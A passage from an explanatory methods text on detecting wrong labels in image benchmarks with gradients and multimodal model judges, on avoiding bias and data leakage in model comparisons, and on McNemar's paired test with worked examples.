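Someone who takes over a trained model may have its training images but no record of the training. By then the model may fit every label, so the loss no longer separates wrong labels from right ones. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, address this case with *gradients*, which measure how much a small change to each of the network's weights would change the loss on an image. Their method needs no clean labels and no further training:

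1. Compute each image's gradient for the weights in part of the network. Drop the signs and divide by the total, which leaves a pattern showing which weights matter most for that image and label.
2. Average the patterns of all images with the same label.
3. Find the other class whose average pattern is most like the image's, and recompute the image's pattern with that class as its label.
4. Flag the image if it fits the new class better than it fitted the old one.

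The pattern survives memorisation because of a simple property of the usual loss. If p is the model's probability for the given label, then

gradient of the loss = −(1 − p) × gradient of the margin

where the margin is the label's raw score minus a weighted average of the other scores. As the model memorises the label, p approaches 1 and the gradient shrinks towards zero. Dividing by the total cancels the factor 1 − p, so the pattern remains.

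Li and colleagues tested their method on 22 combinations of pretrained network and noisy labels, using two networks and running each combination five times. They measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a random wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a random correct one. Their method averaged 0.949, while other scores that use only the final model averaged between 0.73 and 0.89. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 labels with about 40% human errors, the method found 72% of the wrong labels with 97% precision. On CIFAR-100, with a similar share of human errors, it found 45% with 96% precision.

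They also ran confident learning in the 11 settings that used the vision transformer. It separated wrong labels from right ones about as well as the new method (an AUROC of 0.969 against 0.958). It estimated the number of errors more accurately, but its precision was lower (85% against 94%). Confident learning needed four extra models and about 23 minutes, while the new method took 14 seconds to check 5,000 images.

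Faulty labels are much easier to find with an early copy of the model. On the same CIFAR-10 labels, the loss after two passes through the training data had an AUROC of 0.980, compared with 0.965 for the new method on the final model. Li and colleagues did not test area under the margin, which needs the training history, so there is no direct comparison with the best methods in Pickler and colleagues' study.

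The new method misses most confusions between similar classes. On CIFAR-100, it found 54% of the human labeling errors where the wrong label came from a different superclass, but only 28% of those where it came from the same superclass. This matters when comparing classifiers, because confusions between similar classes are the errors a classifier can learn to reproduce.

### Multimodal language models as judges

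Multimodal language models can also check labels. Guo tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol by showing them each image with a list of possible classes and their definitions. The list contained the benchmark's label and up to four alternatives proposed by other classifiers. Guo counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it.

| Images | Share of labels wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
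| ImageNet, chosen at random | 11% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet, chosen by failure screens | 50% | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet-Hard, images from ImageNet | 32% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-Hard, other images | 41% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet-A | 10% | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The first three rows use Volkov and colleagues' relabelling as the reference, and the last two use a single volunteer's check of those images. The volunteer found only 14 wrong labels in the ImageNet-A sample, and the judges caught one of them. The judges' true recall on such images could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to about a third.

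Some of the apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements. Guo scored Beyer and colleagues' human relabelling against the same reference, and its precision on the random images was 0.36 and its recall 0.56. The judges were more precise than the earlier human relabellers but caught fewer of the errors.

The judges' error rates on one set of images can be very misleading when applied to another. The judges flagged 4.0% of a larger ImageNet-A sample as mislabelled. Correcting this figure with their error rates on ImageNet gave an estimate of 0% to 3%, well below the volunteer's 10%. Researchers who use model judges should therefore have people check a sample from the same dataset, including some labels that the judges did not flag.

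### When models clean the test that ranks them

Using a model to help clean a test set can give that model an advantage on it, even if every correction is right. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, are tested on a set with 140 mislabelled images. Both classify 60 of these images correctly. On another 40, A is right and B's answer matches the wrong label, and the reverse is true for the last 40. The models tie on the original labels and would still tie if all 140 were corrected.

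Now suppose a researcher checks only the images on which A disagrees with the label. The researcher finds the 60 shared images and the 40 on which only A is right. After the labels are corrected, A gains 100 correct answers. B gains 60 but loses the 40 it was credited with for matching wrong labels, so A finishes 80 images ahead. On a test set of 10,000 images, that is a false lead of 0.8 percentage points.

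Models can also influence which label replaces the old one. In Guo's audit, hiding the classes that competing models had proposed hardly changed the judges' precision and recall, so the proposals probably had little influence. But a judge can still be biased toward the kind of answer that similar models give. A language model should therefore not determine the final labels of a test used to compare it or a closely related model with others.

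The surest way to make the comparison fair is to treat the models alike. Researchers can check every image where any model disagrees with the label, show the proposed answers in random order without the models' names, and let people decide which are correct.

### Preparing the comparison

A fair comparison of two designs or training methods requires both models to have the same training images, labels and pretraining, and similar effort in tuning. Otherwise the result may reflect differences in data or tuning. Finished models, such as a supervised classifier and an image-text model, have usually been trained on different data, so comparing them can show which does better on a task, but not why.

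All images of one patient, scan or scene should go on the same side of the split between training and test data. When Yagis and colleagues did not follow this rule, classifiers reached about 95% accuracy on brain scans whose diagnoses had been assigned at random. Researchers should search for near-duplicates, including mirrored and rotated copies, before splitting the data, so that each group of copies also stays together. To compare two models that are already trained, they can instead remove every test image that has a copy in either model's training data and score both models on the remaining images.

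Experiments that remove suspect images from the training data need a random control, since a smaller training set can itself change accuracy. Li and colleagues retrained their networks without the flagged images and, separately, without an equal number of randomly chosen ones. Removing the flagged images raised accuracy by 11.5 points on average, while removing random ones produced changes from −1.7 to +1.8 points, so the gain came from which images they removed. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang used the same control on ImageNet's training set and found a much smaller benefit, perhaps partly because the validation labels share many of the training set's errors.

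Researchers should report original and corrected scores side by side, for the same images. For example, Guo's strict scoring of ImageNet-Hard left out images with no ImageNet class. Comparing the best model's corrected score with its original score on the whole ImageNet half would have made its 1.0-point gain look like 2.8 points. An independent audit caught a mistake of this kind in an early version of Guo's analysis.

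### A paired test

*McNemar's test* uses only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't affect the gap between their scores. The following example uses invented numbers for a test set of 10,000 images.

| | B matches the label | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A matches the label | 9,000 | 260 |
| A does not | 200 | 540 |

A scores 92.6% and B 92.0%. If the models were equally good, each of the 460 images in dispute would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The difference between the two counts would then have a standard deviation of about √460, so

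z = (260 − 200) / √(260 + 200) = 2.8

A difference at least this large would arise by chance only about 0.5% of the time. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of images would give a z of only 1.6, and luck would seem a plausible explanation for the lead.

The test shows that A probably matches these labels more often, but its lead may come from wrong labels. To find out, people can check every image on which the models gave different answers. These are the 460 disputed images and some of the 540 on which neither model matched the label, say 190, so the check covers 650 images instead of 10,000. The other images cannot change the gap, whatever their correct labels are, because both models gave the same answer. The checkers should not know which model gave which answer.

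| Images with different answers | Number | A is right | B is right | Neither is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matched the original label | 260 | 200 | 45 | 15 |
| Only B matched the original label | 200 | 10 | 185 | 5 |
| Neither matched the original label | 190 | 20 | 50 | 120 |
| All | 650 | 230 | 280 | 140 |

A led by 60 images on the original labels, but B leads by 50, or 0.5 points, on the corrected ones. The new z is 50/√510, or about 2.2, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. An image for which both answers are valid counts as a tie and drops out of the test. The check gives the corrected gap between the models. Finding either model's corrected accuracy would also require checking images on which they agree.

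The calculation assumes that the images are independent. Ten scans of one patient provide less evidence than scans of ten patients, so medical comparisons should treat the patient as the unit of analysis. The calculation also assumes that the researcher chose the two models in advance. Guo's 103 models form 5,253 pairs, and even if all the models were equally good, about 260 of those pairs would appear to differ in a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

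A paired test compares two particular trained networks, but training the same designs again would give slightly different ones. If runs vary as much as Feldman and Zhang's did on CIFAR-100, the gap between single runs of two equally good methods has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so a lead of 0.6 could be due to chance in training. Averaging five runs of each method reduces that standard deviation to about 0.18 points. Noisy training data can require more runs. In Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang's experiments on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.23 points when 20% or 40% of the labels were wrong, but reached 1.9 points when 70% were.
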